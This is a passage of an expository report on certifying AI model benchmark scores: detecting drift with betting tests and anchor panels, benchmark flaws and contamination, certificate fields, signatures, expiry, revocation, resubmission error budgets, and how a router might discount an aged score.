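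To try out the test, the researchers fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. For the Llama versions that differed least from the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of trials, using up to 2,000 answers. It needed fewer answers, often hundreds, for more heavily altered versions. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

A tester can use each stored result for only one bet. If M fixed a bug by luck in March, that bug is likely to show up as a loss in every later run, and a tester who reused the March result would count the same luck each time. Richter and colleagues could generate new answers from the original model as needed, but an issuer that will lose access to the original has to store enough answers in advance.

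The betting test detects a change more slowly after a long period without one. While M stays the same, the stake gradually shrinks, and after 25 losses and 25 gains it is only about 0.013. If M then gets worse, the tester must first win back those losses, so detection takes more than twice as long. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to notice a change soon after it happens. One common method resets the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so earlier good results don't delay detection. However, this method will eventually raise a false alarm even if M never changes. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer, but real changes then take longer to detect.

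### Anchor tasks and the LiveNerf experiment

Most tasks in a typical test do little to detect change, because the model always solves them or always fails them. A tester can leave most of these out of the anchor tasks, a small fixed set that is re-run regularly. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes a public experiment of this kind, LiveNerf, which began about two and a half days after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. It was meant to test whether models get worse after launch, as users often suspect.

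NinjaHawk first gave the model 2,336 questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge, four times each. The model answered about 93% correctly on the first attempt, and it got about 97% of the questions either right every time or wrong every time. NinjaHawk took a fixed panel of 78 questions from the rest and ran it every day with 12 control questions, using the same version of Claude Code and the same prompts and grading. The model scored 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither change met the threshold NinjaHawk had set in advance.

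Anchors with a success rate near 50% are the most sensitive to a general loss of ability. On the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, a small change in ability changes a task's success rate p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). For a fixed number of runs, the random error in the measured rate is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The number of runs needed to detect a given loss of ability is therefore proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), so it takes nearly three times as many runs at 90% as at 50%, and about 25 times as many at 99%.

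Kübler and colleagues used the same idea to shorten a test of 12,032 questions. They ran a model on it ten times with a little added randomness and found 5,604 questions whose outcome never changed. When they compared compressed versions of the model with the original, 86 to 89% of the questions that switched between right and wrong were among the remaining ones.

A few easy anchor tasks are worth keeping in the panel because they help detect faults that make requests fail outright. If 5% of requests return nothing, a panel score of 50% falls by only 2.5 points, which would be hard to see. On 100 tasks that the model otherwise always solves, the same fault has a 99% chance of causing at least one failure.

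Anchor scores can't replace the certified score. Opus 5.5 got 93% of all the questions right but only 58% of the panel, because NinjaHawk chose panel questions whose answers were unstable. Changes in the panel score don't carry over directly to the full score either. If none of the other questions changed, a fall of 6.6 points on the 78 panel questions would lower the score on all 2,336 questions by only 0.2 points. An alarm on M's anchors would therefore be a reason to re-run the 400 bugs, and the new certified score would have to come from that re-run.

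The runs used to select anchors shouldn't serve as the baseline. Some tasks appear to have a pass rate of about 50% after four attempts only because of luck. Their scores will later move towards their true rates, which can look like a change in the model. NinjaHawk avoided this by measuring a separate ten-day baseline after finalizing the panel.

LiveNerf could reliably detect only a change of about 6.6 points between ten-day windows. NinjaHawk also tested how it responded to changes made on purpose:

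| Deliberate change | Accuracy | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low instead of high reasoning effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

These trials used fewer runs than a ten-day window, but they show that accuracy alone could miss even the substitution of an older model. Answer length changed much more clearly. In the daily runs, the median length stayed between 588 and 606 tokens, which is some evidence against a large hidden cut in reasoning effort. Length is easy to record, and a sudden change in it is a good reason to run a larger test, although shorter answers aren't necessarily worse.

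The result also applies only to the kinds of tasks on the panel. LiveNerf doesn't test long conversations or coding agents, where people may notice problems first. Anthropic's own evaluations also missed the server faults of August 2025.

Failing to detect a change doesn't show that there was none. To rule out a meaningful change, a tester chooses in advance the largest change that wouldn't matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes these checks, called equivalence tests. Suppose M loses 14 bugs and gains 12 in a re-test. The change is −0.5 points with a standard error of about 1.3, and the 90% interval usual for this test runs from −2.6 to +1.6. If the laboratory had set its limit at four points, it could say that M's score was within four points of the old one. With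 a standard error of 1.8 points per comparison, LiveNerf can't rule out a real fall of four points in the last window.

Nerf Bench, another tracker, uses a fixed 10% band instead of a margin that depends on the amount of data. If that means ten percentage points, the band suits only some test sizes. Suppose 10% of tasks change outcome between runs. With 20 tasks, an unchanged model would fall outside the band about 7% of the time. With 400 tasks, false alarms would almost disappear, but the band would miss a real eight-point fall about 90% of the time.

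Kübler and colleagues found both kinds of error in rules proposed by other researchers. A two-point threshold would have missed a loss of 0.79 points in a compressed Llama model, although the loss was highly significant over 25,000 questions. A rule that flags a model when 5% of its answers switch between right and wrong would have flagged another compressed version whose overall accuracy hadn't fallen.

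### How a test wears out

Even a statistically significant change in score may come from the test rather than the model. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks, in August 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each candidate task. Many developers used it to compare coding models, but it wore out in several ways at once. OpenAI announced on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

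The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned. One required a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

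That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. The flaws had been there since 2024, but they matter more as models improve, because flawed tasks make up more of the remaining failures.

Anchors have the same weakness from the start, because a task with a wrong answer key can easily look like one of intermediate difficulty. In LiveNerf, NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions and found eight with answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 that were ambiguous. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged, since replacing questions halfway would have changed the test, and separately calculated how much the faulty ones affected the results.

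Models had also seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks come from public repositories, which AI developers commonly use as training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and in its written reasoning the model recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, sometimes word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks.

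Leaked answers can't change the score of a model whose weights stay the same, unless its harness lets it search the web. If M is unchanged, publishing the test's 400 bugs in June won't help it in December. The leak matters when the laboratory tests M's successor, or when the holder has quietly replaced M.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If all of those had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so some broken tasks must have been passable. OpenAI did find tests so incomplete that unfinished repairs passed, which means broken tests can raise a score as well as lower it.

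A sound test can also become too easy, or saturated. On SvelteBench, which measures how well models write code for the web framework Svelte, 39 of 286 models tie at 100.0%. Such a test can't show that a top-scoring model has improved, and it is slow to show a decline, because a strong model can lose a lot of ability before it starts to fail easy tasks.

The software around a test can break too. OpenAI notes that some tests in the original SWE-bench could pass or fail depending on the operating system or Python version. When Kübler and colleagues tested a four-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, its score fell from 57% to 18%. A spot check with different serving software showed a much smaller loss, which suggested a bug in the first serving program. They also dropped a mathematics test for that model because a fault in reading its answers had given even the original version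 a near-zero score.

M's laboratory can catch many such faults before it reruns M. It can rerun the tests on the accepted repair for each bug, and if one that passed in March now fails, the environment has changed. To check the grader, it can regrade M's stored answers from March. If the December grader accepts only 304 of the 312 repairs accepted in March and still rejects the answers rejected then, the grader, rather than M, may account for eight of the twelve missing repairs. This check is especially useful when the grader is a language model, because its provider may update it without notice.

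### New tasks and control models

Testers usually respond to leaked answers by continually writing new tasks. LiveCodeBench records when each programming problem was published, so a tester can use only those published after a model's training data ends. IBM's *Beyond the leaderboard* describes LiveXiv, which tests models on charts, tables and prompts they haven't seen before instead of a fixed set of questions. OpenAI favours tasks that experts write privately.

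New tasks make it harder to compare scores over time. Wang compares this to two students who sit different years' exams, where the one with the higher mark may have had the easier paper. If the laboratory replaces M's 400 bugs with 400 new ones and the score falls to 73%, the new bugs may be harder. The laboratory also loses the benefit of pairing, so it would need 1,786 bugs in each run instead of 490 to detect a four-point fall.

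Control models can show whether the test has become harder. Fronset's *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved* describes a benchmark whose scores shifted slightly after 16 October 2026. Several models fell by exactly 0.07 on a scenario-analysis task, including Claude Opus 5.5, which fell to 8.14. Separate changes in each model would be unlikely to produce the same figure, so the task or its grading probably changed. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash fell by 0.13 on that task and also fell on every other task Fronset measured. Fronset subtracts the shared 0.07, leaving a fall of 0.06 that might be due to MiMo itself, and suggests re-testing the model before drawing a conclusion. Fronset sells a routing service based on these scores and gives no margins of error for them.

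The best control is an open model that the tester runs on its own machine, with the weights and serving software frozen. A hosted control's score may fall because the provider changed the model, but if a frozen control's score falls by more than noise can explain, the test has changed. Suppose M drops from 78% to 73% on the same 400 bugs while a frozen control drops from 60% to 56%. The best estimate of M's own change is then −5 − (−4), or −1 point.

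The control adds its own noise. If the changes in M's score and the control's score each have a standard error of 1.6 points, the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2. Averaging over three controls reduces this to about 1.8 if their errors are independent. Subtracting the control's change also works only if the fault affects every model equally. If a grader starts requiring a particular output format, M's score could fall while a control that already uses the format is unaffected. To reduce this risk, the tester can choose controls that resemble M in skill and style, and regrade stored answers.

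A frozen control can also help detect leaked answers. Suppose M's successor repairs 85% of the old bugs but only 76% of a new set, while a control trained before anyone published either set repairs 60% and 59%. The new bugs seem to be only one point harder, so the other eight points of the successor's drop suggest that leaked repairs raised its old score. With 400 bugs in each set, however, that eight-point estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so the laboratory would need a larger new set before it could conclude that leaked answers raised the score.

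## What the certificate must record

M's laboratory can compare a December test with the March one only if it recorded in March what it tested and how. The sentence "M scored 78% on Python bug repair" leaves out almost all of that information. Each field below guards against a particular mistake in using that sentence.

### The test

The certificate must record the task family and its strata so that a relying party doesn't apply the score to work the laboratory never sampled. The entry needs the inclusion rule as well as the name, because a reader can't tell from "Python bug repair" that the laboratory left out bugs without tests. It should also show which part of a test the score comes from. Reuel and colleagues trace each score through five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. In their example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH is its accuracy on the advanced problems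 in one benchmark of the MATH family.

The metric needs its own entry because testers sometimes use one name for different calculations. *Every Eval Ever* compares two programs that measure perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. The first gave Llama-2-7B a score of 5.47 and the second gave it 8.79. The model's total error was identical, but the first program averaged it over tokens and the second over words.

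The test version should include a hash of the tasks, since a name and a recipe may not be enough to recover them. *Every Eval Ever* describes a re-run of a published test that followed the original recipe but drew different examples, because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows.

The date of first publication helps a reader judge whether a model could have learned the answers in training. M's test needs separate entries for the selection of bugs and for the bugs themselves. The laboratory has never published its selection of 400 bugs, but the bugs and their fixes appeared in public repositories during 2025. A model trained on data from 2026 may have seen every fix, so recording only "unpublished test" would mislead the reader.

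The certificate must record the day the test was run, because a later date makes old evidence look new. Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models and datasets, lets people attach scores to a model. According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the date is optional and defaults to the file's commit time. If M's holder uploaded the March result on 1 September without a date, it would look six months newer than it is. The *Every Eval Ever* schema requires the record's creation date but not the test date. In EvalEval's *Review summary*, which collects comments on the schema from the coalition behind it, a reviewer says the test date "isn't often available" for results copied from elsewhere.

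### The system

The certificate needs to record both the model name the tester requested and the name the server returned. A difference between them reveals a redirect, provided the server reports the model it really used. The certificate should also include a hash of the weights, to detect new weights under an old name, and state how the tester calculated it. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes hashing a small model in one pass and a large one layer by layer. The two methods give different hashes for identical weights, so someone who used the wrong one would mistakenly report that the weights had changed.

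The certificate must record the base model and fine-tuning history so that a customer doesn't assign the base model's scores to a tuned model. This entry must include any adapter, because the base model's hash doesn't cover it.

Recording the host, numerical precision, filters and settings guards against service changes and differences between hosts. Testers seldom record these details. In the *Every Eval Ever* collection, 98% of results don't identify the platform that ran the model. For results reported by both a developer and an outside tester, Reuel and colleagues found that the outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test and the developers had filled in none. If the laboratory can't find out one of these details, it should write "not disclosed", because a reader might take a blank under "filters" to mean that M had none.

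The certificate must record the harness version so that readers don't mistake a change of tools for a change of model. *Every Eval Ever* includes results on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research. With the Claude Code harness, moving from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 raised the score from 42.2% to 77.8%. With the CORE-Agent harness, the same change lowered it from 51.1% to 42.2%. The test has only 45 tasks, so the fall is a difference of four tasks and could be chance, but the rise is a difference of 16. A reader who saw Opus 4.5's 42.2% without knowing which harness was used would badly underestimate what the model could do in Claude Code.

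### The result and what happens to it later

The certificate should record the numbers of successes and trials so that a reader can work out the uncertainty. A score of 78% could mean 39 of 50, with an interval of about 67 to 89%, or M's 312 of 400, with an interval of 74 to 82%. The certificate should also link to a file of the results for each bug and include the file's hash, since a paired re-test needs those results.

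The certificate should name the issuer, so the reader knows who vouches for the score, and state the issuer's relationship to the holder. It should also record the number of earlier attempts at certification, because a holder who can choose among several results will show the best one.

The remaining fields concern what happens after the test. The most recent check on anchor tasks guards against unannounced changes. An expiry date protects people who have forgotten how old the certificate is. A list of voiding events specifies in advance which changes invalidate the certificate, so the holder can't replace M and then argue that the new version is essentially the same. An address for revocation notices lets someone with a saved copy check whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate.

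The laboratory can't add a June anchor check to a certificate it signed in March without invalidating the signature. It therefore needs a certificate that never changes and a separate, short status record that it signs again after every check. The certificate contains the address of the status record.

M's certificate could look like this:

| Field | Entry for M |
|---|---|
| Task family | Python bugs that someone reported in a public repository in 2025, each with a test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards |
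| Strata | Single-file and multi-file, according to the accepted repair |
| Metric | Share of bugs that M repairs on its first attempt |
| Test version | Version 1.0, 400 bugs; SHA-256 of the task files begins 5c1e90 |
| First publication | Bugs and fixes during 2025; selection of bugs unpublished |
| Test date | 1 March 2026, 09:00 to 17:00 UTC |
| Model name | Requested `m-2026-02-15`; server returned `m-2026-02-15` |
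| Weight hash | SHA-256 of the weight files begins 9af3d2, according to the holder |
| Base model and fine-tuning | M is the base model; no further training, no adapter |
| Host and precision | Holder's own API; 16 bits, according to the holder |
| Filters | Version not disclosed; no blocked requests, no answers from another model |
| Settings | High reasoning effort; temperature 1; up to 200,000 tokens per bug |
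| Harness | Version 2.3; file editor and program runner; 30 minutes per bug |
| Result | Single-file 216 of 240; multi-file 96 of 160; no undelivered answers; SHA-256 of the bug-by-bug results begins e07b44 |
| Issuer | The laboratory, which the holder paid; first attempt |
| Expiry of the evidence | 1 September 2026 |
| Voiding events | New weights, an adapter or a redirect; new default settings; a new filter that affects code; any change to the tools |
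| Status and revocation | Address of the laboratory's status record |

Only the holder vouches for two of the entries, which are marked so that readers can trust them less than the laboratory's own measurements.

The status record for 1 June might read: "Valid. Anchor tasks: 97 successes in 200 runs, against 101 in 200 at the baseline." The counts matter because a check of this size can reliably detect only a change of about 14 points or more on the anchor tasks, so "No change found" alone would be far too reassuring.

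### What existing formats leave out

No existing format has all of these fields. The table below covers five kinds of format, three of which are already in use or being built. Hugging Face describes its evaluation results as a work in progress. *Every Eval Ever*, now at version 0.2.2, has a public repository of results. Agents use the A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol to find and call one another, and each agent publishes a card describing itself. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the card's fields.

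The other two are proposals. The capability-bound certificate comes from *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*. The last column combines Sharif's lifecycle draft with *Agent Public Key Infrastructure (APKI)* (Sharif, 2026), which describes certificates for agents. Sharif submitted both drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They are individual drafts, not standards, and both expire in October 2026.

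| Field | Hugging Face results | *Every Eval Ever* | A2A agent card | Capability-bound certificate (proposal) | IETF drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task family | Dataset and task | Test name and dataset | Self-described skills | No | No |
| Test version | Optional | Optional task IDs | No | No | No |
| First publication | No | No | No | No | No |
| Test date | Optional | Optional | No | No | Time of attestation |
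| Model identity | Model's repository | Model name | Agent version only | Provider, model and version | Model, version and weight hash |
| Fine-tuning history | No | Free-form details | No | No | Link from a quantized copy to its source |
| Host and settings | Free-form notes | Optional | Service address | Settings for repeating answers | Hardware and precision |
| Harness | Free-form notes | Name and version | No | Hash of the tool list | Framework name |
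| Successes and trials | Score only | Score; sample size optional | No | No | No |
| Tester | Optional | Organisation and its relation to the developer | No | No | Optional |
| Anchor check | No | No | No | No | No |
| Expiry | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voiding events | No | No | No | Any change to the tools | Low trust score |
| Revocation | No | Proposed flags | No | Yes | Lists, live checks and notices |
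| Signature | Optional proof of the run | No | Optional | Yes | Yes |

Some of the five formats record test results and others expire, but none does both. None records when the test first became public. An A2A card must list the agent's skills, which Google Cloud describes as behaviours the agent is "likely to succeed at", but it has no field for evidence that the agent succeeds at them.

People also may not use a field well just because a schema includes it. *Every Eval Ever* requires the harness name and version, but accepts "unknown" for both. The EvalEval reviewers point out that the schema can't distinguish a score for one language from an average over all languages. M's 90%, 60% and 78% would also look like three results of the same kind in this schema.

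An issuer could fill many of the gaps by combining formats. The APKI draft has an optional field for the address of supporting evidence, which could link to a full *Every Eval Ever* record. A2A cards allow extensions, so an agent could attach its certificate to its card. The issuer would still have to add the first publication date, the anchor checks and the expiry date of the evidence.

### How a certificate binds a model and its tools

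The issuer signs a record by hashing it and combining the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record hasn't changed. Two programs may write the same fields in a different order, which would change the hash, so both sides have to put the record into a standard form before hashing it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this step for A2A cards and advises developers to treat the cards as untrusted input.

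The capability-bound certificate uses the same method to detect changes in an agent's tools. The issuer prepares it in three steps:

1. It writes down the provider, the model's ID and the model's version.
2. It lists every tool with its ID, version, permissions and a hash of its code, or of its public description if the code is secret. It puts the list into a standard form and calculates a single SHA-256 hash for the whole list.
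3. It adds a start date, an end date and limits on what the agent may do, then signs everything.

When the agent later asks for access, a verifier makes four checks and refuses if any of them fails. It follows the chain of signatures back to an authority it trusts, and confirms that nobody along the chain granted more power than they had. It hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. It checks that the agent's limits allow this kind of access. It also checks whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. The published procedure doesn't list a check of the end date, so a developer should add one.

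Suppose M's agent has a file editor and a program runner, and someone adds a web browser. The new list has a different hash, so the verifier refuses access even though the signature is still valid. Removing a tool or updating its version has the same effect. New conversations and memories don't change the hash because they aren't on the list. The check took about 97 microseconds in tests of the basic version, so a router could run it on every request.

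This strictness also suits a test score. If M gained a browser, it might look up published fixes, and the 78% would no longer reflect what it can do. But a new certificate of tools takes almost no work, while a new score requires running 400 repair tasks. After a trivial tool update, the laboratory may prefer to mark M's certificate as stale and run the anchor tasks before deciding whether to repeat the full test.

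The model's version is a signed entry separate from the tool hash. A provider that swaps the weights but keeps the version will pass all four checks. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* relies on secure hardware or repeated requests to catch such a swap.

Sharif's lifecycle draft instead has the provider sign every answer together with the model's version, its weight hash and the time. A router could compare the hash on each answer with the one on M's certificate and notice an openly declared replacement at once. But the provider's own server supplies the hash, so unless secure hardware confirms the hash, the comparison is only as reliable as the provider. The signed data also omit the system prompt, filters and reasoning effort, and the draft excludes tests of behaviour from its scope.

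### Why a valid signature doesn't keep a score current

Suppose the holder gives M new weights on 1 April. The signature on the March certificate is still valid, because checking it involves only the text and the laboratory's key, and neither has changed. The signature proves that the laboratory made this statement about 1 March, but not that the laboratory counted correctly or that M would score 78% today.

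Readers can make the same mistake with badges that say "verified". On Hugging Face, the badge means that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own job service with a particular testing program. On EvalEval's site, a "verified" checkmark means that an organisation submitted the results through its own account, which shows that the numbers come from that organisation. Neither the badge nor the checkmark requires anyone to look at the model again.

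### Short expiry and revocation

To stop people relying on an old certificate, the issuer can either set an early expiry date or set a later one and announce when the certificate is no longer valid.

Short expiry is simple because a relying party needs only a clock, and it works even when nobody has noticed a problem. Sharif's APKI draft recommends certificates that last one hour, within a range of five minutes to 24 hours, and renewal halfway through. If someone steals an agent's key, the certificate stops working within the hour.

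Revoking a long-lived certificate is faster than waiting for it to expire, but someone has to discover the problem, the issuer has to publish the revocation and the relying party has to check for it. Ordinary revocation lists are updated hourly or daily. The APKI draft calls for updates at least every 60 seconds, and for servers that return the status of a single certificate in under a second. If such a server is down, a router has to choose between refusing M and trusting a certificate that the issuer may have withdrawn.

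Suppose a router sends M 1,000 bugs a day and the holder replaces M on 1 April. If the router checks only the expiry date of 1 September, it will apply the old score to 153,000 bugs. If the holder reports the replacement and the router reads the status record every day, it will apply the old score to about 1,000. If the holder doesn't report the replacement, revocation won't help until an anchor check raises an alarm.

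A short expiry doesn't ensure that a certificate's score is recent, because the laboratory can renew the certificate without running a new test. It could re-sign M's certificate every hour from 1 March to 1 December, producing 6,600 signatures based on one test. The latest signature would never be more than an hour old, but the evidence would be nine months old by the end. A certificate therefore needs separate expiry dates for the signature and the evidence, and renewing the signature must not extend the evidence's expiry date. The APKI draft separates the time of an attestation from the life of the certificate, but it doesn't say how old an attestation may be.

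M's laboratory can combine the two methods by signing a new status record every day, each valid for one day. The holder can attach the latest record to the certificate, so the router doesn't have to contact the laboratory. If the holder can't produce a recent record, the router treats the certificate as stale. Web servers already do this with their own certificates, a practice called stapling.

A revocation notice should give its effective date and the reason, so that a router can distinguish a stale result from one that was wrong from the start, for example because the laboratory's grader had accepted broken repairs. *Every Eval Ever* proposes never deleting a record. A contributor who finds an error either adds a corrected record and links the old one to it, or marks the old one as retracted and explains why. People can then check which of their decisions relied on the old record.

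### Testing until lucky

None of these fields prevents a holder from taking the test repeatedly and showing only the best result. The certificate for that result would still be authentic, recent and accurate about the test it describes. Suppose a large customer accepts only models with a certified score of at least 80%. M's true rate is 78%, so it has about an 18% chance of repairing at least 320 bugs in a fresh sample of 400. With five samples, its chance of reaching 320 at least once is about 64%.

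*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Dingari, 2026) gives the most complete answer so far. It covers registries of skills, which are instruction documents that agents load. A registry lists a submitted skill only if it makes an agent better, but an author whose skill fails can edit it slightly and submit it again.

In the exam, an agent attempts each new task with and without the skill, and the registry compares the results using a betting test like the one for detecting a decline in M. It admits the skill when the stake reaches 20, so a useless skill has at most a 5% chance of passing one exam. In simulation, though, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed at least once in 42.4% of runs.

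Chettupalli and Dingari solve this by sharing one error budget among all the versions of a skill. The first attempt might get a 2.5% risk of wrongful admission, the second 1.25% and the third 0.625%, halving each time, so the total never exceeds 5% however many times the author tries. The stake then has to reach 40 on the first attempt, 80 on the second and 160 on the third. With a shared budget, the useless skill in the simulation was admitted 2.4% of the time.

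Honest authors pay for this with longer exams. The number of tasks needed is roughly

ln(1/a) / K

where a is the permitted risk for that attempt and K is the information each task provides. The same formula works for a claim about M, such as "M repairs more than 70% of these bugs". If M's true rate is 78%, K is the divergence between a 78% and a 70% success rate:

0.78 × ln(0.78/0.70) + 0.22 × ln(0.22/0.30) = 0.016

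At a 5% risk, the laboratory would need about 185 bugs. With the shared budget, it would need about 228 on the first attempt, 271 on the second and 314 on the third. These figures are close to the theoretical minimum, but in Chettupalli and Dingari's calculations from existing skill tests, a standard betting rule needed a median of 2.8 times the minimum.

The best way to divide the budget depends on how many attempts honest authors usually need. If half pass on the first attempt and half on the second, the issuer should give each attempt 2.5%, which requires about 43 extra bugs in M's case. If nearly everyone passes the first time, the issuer can assign almost the whole budget to the first attempt and need almost no extra bugs. Chettupalli and Dingari prove that no scheme of exams fixed in advance can do much better. A large registry also has to limit false admissions across all its skills.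 In their simulation, that requirement was the stricter one in more than 99% of exams after the first 50, so protecting against resubmission required almost no additional testing.

The registry also has to show that it didn't choose easy tasks or hide failed exams. The protocol has four steps:

1. The registry puts a hash of the skill in a public log, so the author can't change the skill afterwards.
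2. The examiner picks a secret number and logs a hash of it together with the exam's rules, including when to stop.
3. A public source of random numbers publishes a value that didn't exist during step 2. The secret and this value together determine the tasks.
4. After the exam, the examiner reveals the secret and publishes the transcripts, so anyone can regenerate the tasks and recalculate the decision.

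If the examiner abandons an exam, its log entry has no result. The protocol doesn't stop a dishonest examiner from leaking the secret during the exam. The budget also depends on recognising resubmissions, since an author who opens a second account might start again with a full 5%.

In small trials with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, each costing less than $10, the exam admitted both skills that Chettupalli and Dingari had written to help, after 28 and 52 tasks with Haiku. It did not admit skills with wrong instructions or one that contained leaked answers. Most existing tests, however, are too short. The median helpful skill in one public benchmark would need about 56 tasks, or 135 with protection across the whole registry, but the benchmark provides only 18 pairs of results.

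The registry has to run the agent with and without the skill during the same period. In simulations, registries that reused an out-of-date baseline passed useless skills 65 to 99% of the time, whichever statistical rule they used. Even a sound exam shows only that the skill helped the agent as the provider served it at the time.

M's certificate reports a score instead of a pass, so an error budget alone doesn't remove the temptation to publish the best of several scores. The laboratory can log every test before it starts and report them all. If the holder pays for five tests of an unchanged M and gets 312, 305, 321, 309 and 313 repairs, the certificate should show the total, 1,560 of 2,000, instead of the best score, 321. If the holder altered M between tests, the laboratory can't combine the counts. It should certify only the version the holder will sell and disclose the other four attempts.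 If the holder chose that version for its score, the laboratory should also test it again on new bugs.

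## How a router should discount an old score

On 6 December 2026, a router has to send a batch of Python bugs to either M or a rival, N. M repaired 312 of 400 bugs (78%) in a test on 1 March, 280 days earlier. The same laboratory tested N on 1 November, 35 days before the routing decision, and N repaired 296 of 400 (74%). M's certificate expired on 1 September, so the router can't rely on the 78% as it stands, but the 400 graded attempts are still some evidence of how well M repairs bugs.

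A simple way to put a number on "something" is a half-life, the time in which a result loses half its weight. After t days, with a half-life of h days, the weight is

weight = 0.5^(t/h)

Multiplying the number of tasks by this weight gives the effective sample size, the number of fresh results that the old ones are still worth. With a half-life of 90 days:

- M's weight is 0.5^(280/90) = 0.116, so its 400 results are worth about 46.
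- N's weight is 0.5^(35/90) = 0.764, so its 400 results are worth about 305.

The router fills the gap with a prior, which is what it would expect of a model it had no results for. Suppose comparable models repair about 60% of such bugs, and the router's operator gives this prior the weight of 50 tasks. The estimates are

M: (46 × 78% + 50 × 60%) / (46 + 50) = 69%

N: (305 × 74% + 50 × 60%) / (305 + 50) = 72%

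M led by four points on the certificates, and N now leads by about three. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same arithmetic in Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the tools and data sources they have used. Cairn's half-life is only three days, which suits a service that constantly receives new ratings. With that half-life, N's 400 results would already count for about a tenth of one task.

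The choice of half-life decides which model wins:

| Half-life | M's results are worth | N's results are worth | M's estimate | N's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 task | 178 tasks | 60.2% | 70.9% |
| 90 days | 46 tasks | 305 tasks | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| 145 days | 105 tasks | 338 tasks | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| 180 days | 136 tasks | 350 tasks | 73.2% | 72.2% |
| No decay | 400 tasks | 400 tasks | 76.0% | 72.4% |

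N's estimate hardly changes, while M's varies by 16 points. The closest thing to a measurement of the half-life comes from Thomas and colleagues' work on LiveCodeBench, where the prediction error more than doubled as the evidence aged from one month to twelve. If that error behaves like a standard error, the evidence lost at least three quarters of its value in those eleven months, so the half-life would be about 165 days or less. With a half-life of 165 days, M is ahead of N by less than a point, and with one of 90 days, it is behind by three.

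The prior also affects which model ranks first. With a 90-day half-life, M stays ahead if the prior is worth fewer than about 16 tasks, or if it is worth 50 tasks but comparable models repair more than about 69% of such bugs. The operator can estimate the prior's weight from the spread of past scores. A prior of 60% worth 50 tasks implies that the true rates of comparable models have a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the actual standard deviation is 10 points, the prior should be worth only 23 tasks, and N's lead shrinks to one point.

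The new ranking is uncertain. M's 69% has a standard error of 4.7 points and N's 72% has one of 2.4, so there is still about a 26% chance that M is the better model. If M is much cheaper, the router may reasonably keep using it.

### Lowering the estimate or widening the interval

Discounting M's results from 400 tasks to the equivalent of 46 leaves its bug repair rate at 78% but raises the standard error of that rate from 2.1 to 6.1 percentage points. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) describes a discounting rule with the same effect, in which the margin of error around an option's average grows as the discounted number of results shrinks.

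M's estimate falls to 69% only because the prior is lower than 78%. If comparable models repaired 85% of such bugs, the same ageing would raise the estimate to 82%. Age widens the interval, but the router needs other evidence to move the estimate in either direction. For example, if the holder announces a filter that passes 15% of bug reports to a weaker model, the router can work out a lower success rate directly.

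Some proposals instead apply the decay to the score itself. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), which concerns how much economic power an AI agent should have, multiplies an agent's certified robustness by e^(−λt). With a 90-day half-life, this rule would turn M's 78% into 9%. The rule could work for limiting permissions, so that an agent gradually loses authority until somebody retests it, but it is useless for forecasting how many bugs M will repair. The paper also describes the decay as slow at first and faster later, whereas an exponential falls fastest at the start.

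Similarly, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lets trust in a skill decay towards zero, with a half-life of about 69 days, and recalculates it when someone updates the skill. That makes sense for software, which collects unpatched vulnerabilities when nobody maintains it. The rule would be backwards for M, because its old score becomes doubtful when somebody updates the model.

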